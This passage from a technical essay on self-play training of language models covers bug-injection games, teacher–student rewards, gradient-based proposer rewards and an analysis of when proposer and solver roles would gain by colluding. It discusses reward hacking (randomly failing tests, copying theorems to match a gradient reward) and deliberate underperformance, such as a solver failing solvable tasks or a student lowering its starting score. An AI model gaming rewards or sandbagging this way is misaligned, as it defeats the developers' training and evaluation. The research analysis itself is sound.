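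The injector could also chain several bugs together in one task. Suppose the solver fixes a certain kind of bug 70 per cent of the time, independently for each bug. A task with four such bugs has a solve rate of 24 per cent. If the solver improves to 90 per cent per bug, the injector can put 13 in a task, for a solve rate of 25 per cent. The injector's expected reward hardly changes, and the solver is still practising the same repair.

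Unlike with the random test, the solver learns something at first. But its improvement on a single skill eventually levels off, because no solver can multiply arbitrarily long numbers without error. By then the injector is earning its highest expected reward and has no incentive to try a different kind of bug.

In Go or chess, more thorough self-play produces stronger players, because winning under the rules is the whole aim. In this game the rules stand in for a different aim, which is to make the solver a better programmer. Wei and colleagues therefore don't want training to explore the game fully, and recommend what they call a "shallower" challenger:

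- **Ground the injector in real data**, such as large and varied collections of repositories or documents, so that its tasks take their variety from the world.
- **Keep it close to its original, instruction-following behaviour.** It can still learn to pass the checks and to judge difficulty roughly.
- **Don't rely on self-play to improve natural language** without continued grounding in human language. Two players can develop a code that works well for their game and that nobody else understands.

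All of this is theoretical, as Wei and colleagues don't report an injector that made tests fail at random or kept raising one kind of difficulty. They add that a model unaware of its own training set-up might never devise the optimal strategy, even if it were superintelligent. The fingerprint trick would also have to appear by chance at least once before training could make it common. Tunnel vision seems more likely, because an injector could drift into it gradually by repeating whatever last earned a good reward.

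### What training did

After 150 updates on 512 GPUs, the model's score had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public problems are more complex. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same repositories with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The gains did not come from practising the test format, because the benchmark problems are written in English and the self-play tasks were not.

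Wei and colleagues put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. The overall gain is much larger, but small differences between versions of the system could be noise.

Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These faults make absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing a model with its own earlier version, because both are graded with the same tests and have the same initial exposure to the problems.

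Two further runs each trained the model in only one role. Training it only to inject bugs lowered its repair score. Training it only to repair, on valid and solvable bugs collected from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than full self-play. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to an evolving supply of bugs and to what the model learns by injecting them, such as how to find the relevant tests and break a program meaningfully. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. If the second is right, part of the benefit comes from the extra practice the model gets as proposer, and has little to do with setting tasks at the right difficulty.

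Training also depended on the injector's prompt. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the injector settled on trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code produced harder bugs and better training. The best results came from alternating that prompt with one that told the injector to undo past changes from the repository's history, which gave it realistic bugs to work from.

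### The feedback that barely mattered

Wei and colleagues then removed the solver's results from the injector's reward, giving it 1 for a bug that passed the checks and −1 for one that didn't. The average score over all 1,231 benchmark problems hardly changed, and they call the advantage of solve-rate feedback slight and largely negligible.

Self-play SWE-RL offers three possible reasons. The injector can learn little from a single number about why a bug was hard. Eight attempts give such a rough estimate of the solve rate that a wide range of bugs has nearly the same expected reward. Bugs that are too easy or too hard waste the solver's training time but don't harm the solver.

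The game analysis describes where an injector would end up if training fully optimised its reward. This result suggests that training had moved only a short way towards that point. Other factors mostly shaped the bugs, including the repositories, the prompts, the checks and the changing weights that the two roles share. The one-line bugs also suggest this. If the solver nearly always fixed them, the formula was penalising the injector for them, but not strongly enough to stop them.

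The simpler reward still trained the injector to write valid bugs, so the result doesn't show that training a proposer is useless. The experiment compares benchmark scores, so the solve-rate reward might still have changed the difficulty of the bugs without helping the solver.

Results from other systems are mixed on whether training the proposer helps. In Absolute Zero, the model kept most of its gain when the proposer wasn't trained. When Chae and colleagues set that proposer's target solve rate to one half, the randomness of the model's outputs hardly changed during training. They concluded that R-Zero, which also targets one half, probably owes its gains to its other components. But training the challenger accounted for much of R-Zero's improvement, and the theorem prover improved less when its Conjecturer was frozen.

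Jiang and colleagues found that their optimisation system did worse when they didn't train the proposer, and also when they changed the proposer's reward to 1 for a correct generation and 0 otherwise. Their original reward reflected the problem's structure, which fits the suggestion that a proposer learns more from feedback about what it wrote than from a success rate.

If the injector's reward is too noisy for it to learn much about difficulty, it is also unlikely to learn the fingerprint trick. More attempts per bug, longer training or a more capable model would strengthen both the useful and the harmful pressure. Wei and colleagues could not test much longer training because their runs became unstable and the model began to write gibberish.

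### Later attempts at the same game

Other groups have since rerun Self-play SWE-RL with their own code and found smaller gains. In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model with 9 billion weights, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6 to 47.0 per cent in three rounds and levelled off at 48.0 by the fifth. Self-play SWE-RL was still the strongest of the five earlier self-play methods they tried. R-Zero, adapted to software, left the model slightly below its starting score.

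Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, started from 101 software issues and a model with 30 billion weights. Their version raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7 to 29.1 per cent, a gain about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. These set-ups suggest that the original result depends heavily on scale. They don't contradict it, because they were smaller than Meta's and used different models.

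Liang and colleagues also counted how many injected bugs gave the solver a training signal. The solver tried to repair each of 63 bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47, succeeded every time on 3 and had mixed results on 13. The 50 bugs with uniform results gave no signal under GRPO. A second, frozen model solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so those 17 were too hard for the current solver but not impossible.

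The remedy resembles PAIRED. The frozen model acts as a teacher, and the injector earns a reward only if its bug is useful. A bug counts as useful if the solver always fails on it and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, in which case the solver learns from the teacher's repairs. It also counts if the solver sometimes succeeds and the teacher succeeds more often. Because the teacher never trains, it can't learn to collude with the injector as PAIRED's antagonist could.

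This version reached 31.7 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, while a version that had the teacher but kept the original injector reward reached 29.9 per cent. The two versions also trained on different tasks, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. The new reward also would not exclude random failures. If every attempt by either model succeeded half the time by chance, the teacher would beat a solver with mixed results in about 30 per cent of cases, and the injector would earn its reward.

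Self-play drifted towards unhelpful tasks in a smaller setting. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one 7B model to break and repair single Python functions. The generator could make any edit and earned the most reward for bugs with an intermediate repair rate. Its bugs became harder, and the fixer got better at repairing them. On realistic bugs, however, the fixer improved early and then got worse, with the largest decline on bugs that people had written or edited.

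This problem is closer to tunnel vision than to the random test, although the paper describes it as a loss of realism, not as a single kind of difficulty. The tests could show that an edit broke the program, but not whether anyone would make such a mistake. Standard self-play repaired 29.1 per cent of the benchmark's bugs on average, only 1.2 percentage points more than a version whose generator was never trained.

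Choi and colleagues then added a pool of 900 reference bugs from people and language models. The generator earned extra reward for edits resembling them, and the fixer practised on some of them directly. One change alone brought the average to 29.5 per cent, the other alone to 30.9, and both together to 36.1. The choice of references also mattered, since a pool of only human-written bugs gave the best score on human-written bugs. These results support the advice to ground self-play in real data, but only for short functions.

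In GASP, Jana and colleagues ground the proposer in difficult problems instead of typical ones. They collected 146 programming problems that their model never solved during ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer writes an easier version of one of these, then a harder version of that easier problem. Compared with unguided self-play, the chance of solving a benchmark problem in 20 attempts rose by 2.5 per cent, and the model eventually solved some problems that every baseline had failed.

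Socratic-SWE replaces the reward for difficulty with one that is higher when training on the generator's task would change the network in a similar direction to training on a trusted set of real problems. A test that fails at random should get about zero reward on average, because the changes it causes have no consistent direction. The full system reached 50.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 47.0 for Self-play SWE-RL after the same number of rounds. But it also gave the generator a library of skills and weaknesses drawn from the solver's past attempts. Without that library the score was 46.2, so the new reward alone did not beat rewarding difficulty. Xiao and colleagues did not test the library with the older reward.

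*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) prevents the proposer from controlling the scoring in a different way. Its proposer works in simulated households, science experiments and phone apps, where it must carry out its own task before setting it, like Alice on the robot arm. The program saves the state the proposer reached and compares the solver's result with it, so the proposer never writes a test. It also saves intermediate states, and a solver that fails the whole task earns partial credit for reaching them. The solver can therefore learn from a task even when every attempt fails, provided that some attempts get further than others.

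## SOAR, INFUSER and CompassPlay: paying the teacher for the student's progress

Rewarding difficulty is an indirect way to get a better solver. The idea of rewarding improvement itself is much older than language models, and Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. Their teacher chose which of several ready-made tasks a student should practise next, such as adding numbers of different lengths. Its reward was the student's score on a task minus the score from the last time the student practised it. If the scores run 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. These add up to the total improvement, 0.6, so the teacher gets the most reward by making the final scores as high as possible. In practice, the teacher chose tasks by the size of the recent rise or fall in score, so that it would also return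 to tasks the student was forgetting. It matched or beat hand-made schedules, and the student learned to solve a Minecraft maze on which direct training had made no progress. Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, later used reinforcement learning to train the teacher, with the student's progress as part of its reward.

A proposer that writes new tasks can't use Matiisen's formula directly, because a new task has no earlier score. Three systems from 2026 instead evaluate each new task by its effect on the student's performance on a fixed set of reference problems.

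### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built SOAR for problems that a model never solves. They had a 3B Llama model attempt competition mathematics problems 128 times each, kept only those it always failed, and used half for training and half for testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reinforce on such problems. SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, which have separate weights. One round goes as follows:

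1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 questions, with an answer to each. It never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, the student trains for ten steps, earning a reward when it matches the teacher's answers.
3. The program tests the trained student on 64 hard problems from the training half, and compares it with the student as it was before training.
4. Every question in the set earns the teacher the same reward, which is the accuracy after training minus the accuracy before. The program averages this over several parallel training runs to reduce noise.
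5. The student goes back to its earlier weights. If the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, the best trained student becomes the new starting point.

SOAR has no verifier for the teacher's answers. Sundaram and colleagues used another language model to check the questions that had led to a new starting point. It judged 63 per cent of the questions well posed but only 33 per cent of the answers fully correct. One question asks for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which has no single answer, but the teacher gave the answer as 2. The researchers conclude that the content and structure of a question matter more than a correct answer for a model that is stuck.

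On hard test problems from the MATH benchmark, direct training gave the model a 9.6 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, whereas direct training with four times as many attempts per problem raised it by only 2.8. On the HARP benchmark, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points. Training on all 6,750 ordinary MATH problems alongside the hard ones worked better than adding SOAR's questions, so SOAR is most useful when easier problems are not available.

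Sundaram and colleagues also tested the same procedure with a teacher rewarded for moderately difficult questions instead of student progress. Its students did worse on both collections. One of the three teachers trained this way wrote questions that brought its students little or no progress on any benchmark. The teachers' questions had also become repetitive. On a measure of the effective number of different questions in a set of 128, the untrained teacher scored 34.9, SOAR's teachers between 32.0 and 34.7, and the difficulty-trained teachers 10.8.

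Three teachers are a small sample, and some of them wrote very good questions. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, the questions from SOAR's HARP run beat those of the difficulty-trained teachers, but the questions from its MATH run only matched them. The untrained teacher also wrote useful questions sometimes, and SOAR mainly made it do so more reliably.

Calculating the reward takes a lot of compute because it requires training students. The reward is also coarse. With 64 test problems, solving one more changes the accuracy by about 0.016, and a useless question earns as much as an excellent one in the same set. Jana and colleagues point out that the signal can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. When *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR for coding tasks, each round needed 16 student training runs, and the 256 questions in a round received only two to four different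 rewards.

### INFUSER: predict the gain from one training step

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a leader–follower game, in which the leader chooses first, taking into account how the follower will respond. The proposer, called the generator, leads by writing questions, and the solver follows by training on them. The generator aims to maximise J(θ*), the solver's accuracy on a target set of problems, where θ* denotes the weights the solver would reach after training fully on the generator's questions.

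Finding θ* would require training the solver to completion after every change in the generator, so INFUSER uses gradients to estimate the effect of only one training step. The gradient of a score is a list with one number for each weight, and it gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the score fastest. A small step changes the score by approximately the inner product of the gradient and the step, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

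INFUSER's reward for a question q with reference answer a is

s(q, a) = cos(∇J, Γ(q, a)).

Here ∇J is the gradient of the solver's accuracy on 800 development questions, and Γ(q, a) is the step the training algorithm would take if it trained on this one question. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For an imaginary solver with two weights and a target gradient of (3, 4), it works like this:

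| Step from training on the question | Predicted change in target accuracy | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.003, 0.004) | +0.025 | 1 |
| (0.0003, 0.0004) | +0.0025 | 1 |
| (0.005, 0) | +0.015 | 0.6 |
| (0.004, −0.003) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.003, −0.004) | −0.025 | −1 |

The first two questions earn the same reward, although one helps ten times as much. Chen and colleagues chose the cosine because the size of a gradient also depends on the length of the answer. The drawback is that the generator earns its reward for moving the solver in a useful direction, however small the step.

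The generator and solver start from the same model but have separate weights. In each round, the generator reads 128 passages from science textbooks and writes eight questions with answers for each. The solver attempts every question eight times. The system uses these attempts both to train the solver and to calculate the generator's reward, so it needs no extra student runs. The added computation is a gradient for each question, plus 6,400 attempts per round at the development questions. A full run took 100 rounds on eight GPUs.

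Chen and colleagues compared INFUSER with systems that reward the proposer for difficulty or for disagreement among the solver's answers. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of general reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3 4B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| R-Zero | 32.2 | 37.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 32.9 | 37.6 |
| SPICE | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| INFUSER | 35.4 | 40.6 |

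SPICE is the closest comparison because it also writes its questions from documents. INFUSER was only 0.4 points ahead of it on the smaller model, and the SPICE figures come from the SPICE paper, not a rerun under the same conditions. INFUSER also had 800 development questions to guide it from SuperGPQA, one of the four tests. They make up about 3 per cent of that test, and Chen and colleagues report little leakage. INFUSER did well as a whole, but these comparisons don't show how much of its lead came from the reward.

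### CompassPlay: change only the reward

*CompassPlay* isolates the reward better. Its coding experiments take Absolute Zero's loop, in which one 7B model plays both roles, and change only what the proposer earns. A task that the solver solves sometimes but not always receives

r(x) = cos(g(x), g_ref),

and any other task incurs a fixed penalty. The gradient g(x) points towards weights that make a verified solution of the task more likely. The reference gradient, g_ref, does the same for 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never sees. The table gives average accuracy late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks:

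| Version | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Proposer not trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The last two rows average three runs each. On coding, the gradient reward's lead of 1.5 points is larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.7 for the difficulty reward and 0.2 for the gradient reward). On mathematics, its lead of 2.7 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.9, so the lead may be partly due to chance. The generated tasks were all about code, but the reward directed the proposer towards mathematics problems, so the mathematics tests weren't entirely outside what the training targeted. The difficulty reward did no better on mathematics than leaving the proposer untrained, although the untrained version had only one run.

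A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours. The rebuilt version of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy, but it was a single run that differed from the original recipe.

In its theorem-proving experiments, *CompassPlay* used separate models as proposer and solver, with no outside reference solutions. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof became the reference. Repeating the theorem with different variable names is an easy way to match that gradient. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. Under the difficulty reward, copying fell below 1 per cent within 40 rounds. In early trials of SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues had also found that a teacher shown sample questions often copied them.

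The remedy was to multiply the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the share of overlapping words and symbols between the conjecture and the original theorem. A copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.9 then scores 0.1, while a new conjecture with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.28. With this change, the system proved as many theorems as it had with the difficulty reward after 150 rounds, using 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. Each version ran only once.

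### In what sense the games are cooperative

These three systems reward the proposer when training on its tasks improves the solver, or seems likely to. In PAIRED, by contrast, the designer lost reward as the protagonist caught up with the antagonist.

Chen and colleagues call their game "cooperative" only in the sense that the generator is rewarded for improving the solver instead of defeating it. They write that, strictly speaking, the game is non-cooperative because the generator and solver have different objectives.

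The solver gets a reward of 1 for matching the generator's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Learning a wrong answer therefore raises the solver's reward, but it lowers the generator's reward if it reduces accuracy on the target problems. The rewards also differ on easy questions, because the solver is rewarded most for questions it always gets right and the generator gets nothing for them. According to Chen and colleagues, the two objectives coincide only if the generated questions have the same distribution as the target problems.

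SOAR and *CompassPlay* also base the solver's reward on the proposed tasks and the proposer's reward on the reference problems. Except at the extremes, the solve rate doesn't determine the proposer's reward. Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time can earn the proposer opposite rewards, so plotting both roles' rewards against the solve rate can't show where their interests align.

### A student that starts lower than it could

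When a teacher is rewarded for a student's improvement, a lower score before the lesson raises the reward as much as a higher score after it. If the student scores 0.5 before the lesson and 0.6 afterwards, the teacher's reward is 0.1. If the student scores only 0.3 beforehand and still reaches 0.6, the reward is 0.3 for the same final result. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

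SOAR measures the student's progress from a score taken before teaching, but the student has no reason to lower that score, because it has its own weights, earns nothing from the teacher's reward, and trains only on the teacher's questions. A lower score would hardly help the teacher either. SOAR's training algorithm compares the reward for each set of questions with the average for the other sets in the same round, and all of them share the same starting score. If two sets take the student to 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards differ by 0.2 whether the student started at 0.5 or 0.3. A lower starting score would only make the average reward pass 0.01 sooner, which is when SOAR moves the student on.

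Freezing the student closes the loophole completely. In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a tutor for its students' chance of solving a problem after a conversation minus their chance without one. The students are language models that never train, so, as Xu and colleagues note, the score without tutoring doesn't depend on the tutor, and rewarding improvement is equivalent to rewarding the final score.

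The rewards in INFUSER and *CompassPlay* don't depend on a starting score that could be lowered. A solver that did badly on the reference problems would change the reference gradient, but the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so poor performance doesn't automatically raise the proposer's reward. In the coding version of *CompassPlay*, the roles share weights, so training the proposer could in principle shift the solver's gradients too, but the formula doesn't imply that such a shift would make the solver worse.

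The vulnerable designs are those in which the student keeps learning and also receives the teacher's reward for improvement. The student could then earn an extra 0.2 by failing the first test, unless it was also rewarded for its score on that test. A teacher could exploit the formula on its own if the system counted gains and ignored losses, by repeatedly lowering the student's score from 0.5 to 0.3 and restoring it, earning 0.2 each time. Matiisen's sum of signed changes prevents this because the loss of 0.2 cancels the gain. Choosing tasks by the absolute size of the change partly reintroduces the problem, because a student that keeps forgetting and relearning a task will keep receiving it.

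The score after teaching can also mislead, because a tutor may raise it by giving away the answer, which the student can then repeat without having learned anything. SHERPA blocks any message that contains the final answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which also trains tutors with a frozen student, concludes that rewarding learning gains is the right objective but isn't enough by itself, because whether the reward favours teaching over telling depends on how researchers measure learning.

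### Training without a learned proposer

All of these rewards exist to train a proposer. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, asked whether the proposer has to learn at all. They began with R-Zero's challenger, which they treat as seeking high-scoring questions while paying a penalty for moving away from what an untrained model would write. That problem has an exact solution:

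q(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(x) is the chance that the untrained model writes question x, r(x) is the question's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a question that scores 1 gains 2.7 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5. The best challenger therefore only reweights questions the untrained model could already write, and a system could sample from the reweighted distribution without training a challenger.

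Sampling from q exactly isn't feasible, so the method, DEO, approximates it:

1. A frozen language model writes 2,000 questions.
2. The same model rewrites each question into a different one, and the solver answers the new version several times.
3. The program scores the new question by how much the answers disagree, using R-Zero's measure and a penalty for repetition. It keeps the new question if the score is higher. If the score is lower by d, it keeps the new question with probability exp(−d/β), which is 45 per cent for d = 0.4 and β = 0.5.
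4. After a number of such passes, the solver trains on the surviving questions, with labels taken from its own answers.

On three models, DEO reached accuracy close to R-Zero's in 52 to 61 per cent less time. R-Zero used larger pools of questions on the two Qwen models, which may explain part of the saving there. On the third model, OctoThinker 3B, the saving was 57 per cent. DEO also did better than a version that trained on the frozen model's first questions without rewriting or selection.

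In R-Zero, training the challenger accounted for between a third and most of the gains. The two results are compatible if the gains depend on fitting the questions to the solver, which selection can do as well as training. Because the generator is frozen, the method doesn't need access to its weights. Deng and colleagues could therefore replace it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, and the solver improved further.

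DEO stops training the proposer but selects questions with the same score, so ambiguous questions can still score highly, as they could in R-Zero. The frozen generator can't learn to produce them more often, though, and the formula limits how much selection can favour them. If scores run from 0 to 1, no question can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the untrained model, which is about 7.4 times for β = 0.5, so a trick that the untrained model almost never writes stays rare. The limit is exact only for ideal sampling, which the rewriting procedure approximates.

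DEO also depends on agreement, as R-Zero does. Deng and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that training makes the solver's answers more consistent across question mixtures close to the original one. The guarantee is that single answers become about as accurate as the starting model's majority vote, and it does not extend to answers the model could never have produced.

Other systems also adapt the tasks without rewarding the proposer. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a frozen copy of the starting model, or a slowly updated average of the student, writes questions on listed topics, and the student's attempts determine which ones to keep. *Question Begets Question* (2026) sorts problems by how often the solver gets them right, then has a teacher model write variants of those the solver usually gets right.

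INFUSER's results favour training the generator. With an instruction-trained 7B model, the full system beat a version with a fixed generator on 10 of 13 benchmarks, and an 8B generator trained alongside the solver did better on mathematics and coding than a frozen 32B one. But a fixed generator that supplies questions without selection is a weaker baseline than DEO's. A closer test would freeze INFUSER's generator and use INFUSER's gradient score to choose among rewritten questions. This would separate the benefit of the score from the benefit of training the generator on it.

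## Would proposer and solver gain by going easy on each other?

A proposer and solver rewarded as a team would gain by going easy on each other under most of the reward formulas described so far. Usually the proposer would set easier tasks, and in a few designs the solver would fail tasks it could solve. But the published training algorithms reinforce each role's outputs with only that role's own reward, which discourages both behaviours. The incentive could return if a designer pooled the rewards or credited a role for the effect of its behaviour on later rounds.

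### What a team would do

A proposer and solver that acted as a team to maximize the sum of their rewards would prefer an easier task whenever it raised the solver's reward by more than it lowered the proposer's.

Absolute Zero is a natural place to start, because Zhao and colleagues state their objective as a sum, with a weight λ on the solver's reward. For eight attempts at a task with solve rate p, the expected total is

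(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ + λp = 1 − (1 − λ)p − (1 − p)⁸.

At λ = 1, the total rises all the way to p = 1. Moving there from the proposer's preferred solve rate of about 0.26 would raise the total only from 0.91 to 1.00, because the proposer would lose 0.65 while the solver gained 0.74. At λ = 0.5, the solver's gain no longer outweighs the proposer's loss, and the total peaks at a solve rate of 0.33. A team whose tasks were too easy would then do better if the solver failed some of them. For a task that the solver could solve 90 per cent of the time, failing often enough to lower the rate to a third would raise the total from 0.55 to 0.79. Harder tasks would have the same effect, so deliberate failure would help only if the proposer couldn't find any.

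The table applies the same calculation to other designs. The totals come from the reward formulas, not from training measurements. U_A is the score of PAIRED's antagonist, and t_A and t_B are Alice's and Bob's step counts.

| Design | Pair's total | Where it is highest | What a team would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure contest (1 − p against p) | 1 | The same everywhere | Nothing to gain |
| Absolute Zero, λ = 1 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | p = 1 | Set easy tasks |
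| Absolute Zero, λ = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5p − (1 − p)⁸ | p ≈ 0.33 | Set hard tasks, or fail easy ones |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 0.2p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸ | p = 1 | Inject easy bugs |
| Maze game | −γ·min(t_A, t_B) | Alice stops at once | Set no real task |
| Program graded on five tests | 1 + the share of tests passed, but 1 if all pass and 0 if none do | Four tests passed | Fail one test on purpose |
| PAIRED, protagonist paid the negative of regret | 0 | The same everywhere | Nothing to gain |
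| PAIRED, protagonist paid for reaching the goal | U_A | The antagonist arrives quickly | Build open rooms |
| Gradient reward, task solved sometimes | Cosine + p | Useful direction, p just below 1 | Set the easiest useful tasks |

In the maze game, Sukhbaatar and colleagues give Alice a reward of γ(t_B − t_A) when Bob is slower than she is, and give Bob −γt_B. The two rewards then sum to −γt_A, which does not depend on Bob's time. With γ = 0.1, a task that takes Alice ten steps gives a total of −1.0 whether Bob needs 25 steps or runs out of time. If the two maximized this total as a team, Bob's speed would not matter unless he was faster than Alice, and their best plan would be for Alice to stop immediately and leave him nothing to do.

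The design graded on five tests comes from *Self-Questioning Language Models*, in which Chen and colleagues give the proposer a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of the tests but not all. The pair earns a total of 1 if the program passes all five tests and 1.8 if it passes four, because the solver loses 0.2 and the proposer gains 1. Their vote on arithmetic answers creates a similar incentive. The pair earns 1.75 on average if three of four answers agree but only 1 if all four agree, so a cooperating pair would have the solver give a different answer in one of every four attempts.

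In PAIRED, the designer and protagonist cannot increase their combined reward by cooperating when both rewards depend on regret. All three players could do so by acting as one team, because their combined reward is the regret, which is largest when the antagonist walks straight to the goal and the protagonist stands still.

Gradient rewards remove the usual conflict over difficulty. In the coding version of *CompassPlay*, the proposer loses no reward when a useful task becomes easier, as long as the solver still fails sometimes. A proposer and solver working as a team would therefore make their useful tasks as easy as that limit allows.

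#### How much depends on the weights

Small changes to a formula can reverse these answers. With Absolute Zero's penalty for wrong answers included, a correct answer is worth 1.5 more than a wrong one. At λ = 1, the total rises from 0.54 at the proposer's preferred solve rate to 1.00 at p = 1, about five times the gain under the basic formula. A team would prefer easy tasks whenever λ is at least two-thirds.

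Other designers have set the same balance between the two rewards, perhaps without considering it. In the robot arm setup, a team would prefer goals that Bob can solve. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, by Chen and colleagues, a rise from 0 to 1 in the Judge's average score for answers lowers the Proposer's reward by a third of a point and raises the Solver's by half a point, so a team would prefer easy tasks.

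Adding the two rewards also assumes that a point for one role is worth as much as a point for the other. If each role trains only on its own reward, nothing sets their relative value, and the roles share an interest only in changes that leave both better off. Absolute Zero offers few of these. Once tasks reach the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's reward, the solver can do nothing to raise that reward in return for easier tasks. The grading on five tests leaves more room, because the proposer could set tasks on which the solver passed four tests instead of two without losing any reward.

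### Which reward reaches which output

A team's incentives affect training only if the algorithm credits the proposer and solver as a team. To see what that would involve, we can use Absolute Zero's summed objective. If we treat the solver's eight attempts as its output, the objective is the average of r_P + λs, where r_P is the proposer's reward and s is the share of attempts that succeed.

Reinforcement learning raises such an average by making outputs more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Let g_P be the change in the network's weights that makes the proposed task more likely, and g_S the change that makes the solver's eight answers more likely. Both the task and the answers helped to produce the total, so the gradient of the objective is the average of

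(r_P + λs)(g_P + g_S) = r_P·g_P + λs·g_S + λs·g_P + r_P·g_S.

| Term | Output that becomes more likely | Reward responsible | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_P·g_P | The task | Proposer's | Proposer learns to set tasks of its preferred difficulty |
| λs·g_S | The answers | Solver's | Solver learns to solve |
| λs·g_P | The task | Solver's | Proposer learns to set easier tasks |
| r_P·g_S | The answers | Proposer's | Solver learns to fail, except on very hard tasks |

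The last two are cross terms, in which one role gets credit for the other's reward. An algorithm that maximised the stated sum would need all four terms.

The cross terms would change the solver's training considerably. The proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which changes by −1 + 8(1 − p)⁷ for each unit increase in p. The solver's weighted reward changes by λ. Adding the two gives the strength with which the full gradient would push the solver to succeed more often:

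| Solve rate p | Own reward only, λ = 1 | Summed objective, λ = 1 | Summed objective, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.83 | 3.33 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.0005 | −0.50 |

At λ = 1, the solver would learn hard tasks faster than on its own reward, but it would have almost no incentive to improve on tasks it already solves half the time. At λ = 0.5, training would push it to fail any task it solved more than a third of the time. Neither looks like a good way to train a solver, so it matters whether the algorithm actually optimizes the sum.

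During training, Zhao and colleagues give each response the reward of the role that produced it. The algorithm compares that reward with the average for the same role and task type. It never adds one role's reward to the other's, so it keeps the first two terms and drops the cross terms. The published list of training settings has no value for λ. The balance between the roles comes from the batch, which holds 64 outputs for each combination of role and task type, and from a rescaling step that divides each role's advantages by the spread of its rewards.

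The algorithm therefore trains two players with separate interests, although the paper describes a single objective. This mismatch helps keep the players from colluding.

Other systems also credit the roles separately. Lu and colleagues use the proposer's own results to update their search model on the proposer's searches. In the maze game, Alice and Bob have separate weights. Jiang and colleagues train their optimisation model in alternating stages, one for each role. Chen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Evolve applies the updates for all three roles together, but calculates each from that role's reward.

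The proposed task is part of the solver's prompt, and the solver's update usually changes the probability of the answer, not of the prompt. So when the solver is rewarded for solving an easy task, the update doesn't directly make the model more likely to write that task again.

### What subtracting an average does

The average that an algorithm subtracts from each reward, called the baseline, determines whether an easy task looks like a success for the solver.

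Suppose a solver attempts two tasks eight times each, gets the easy one right seven times and gets the hard one right once. Its average reward is 0.875 on the easy task, 0.125 on the hard one and 0.5 overall. GRPO subtracts the average for each task. Absolute Zero subtracts an average for the role, which here covers both tasks. The table leaves out the rescaling step that follows:

| Answer | Reward | Minus the task's average | Minus the role's average |
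|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, right | 1 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| Easy task, wrong | 0 | −0.875 | −0.5 |
| Easy task, mean of eight | 0.875 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Hard task, right | 1 | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| Hard task, wrong | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Hard task, mean of eight | 0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |

Subtracting the task's average reward removes what the solver earned because the task was easy, leaving the difference between its better and worse answers to the same task. The solver's raw reward is highest on tasks it always solves, but those tasks don't change the network.

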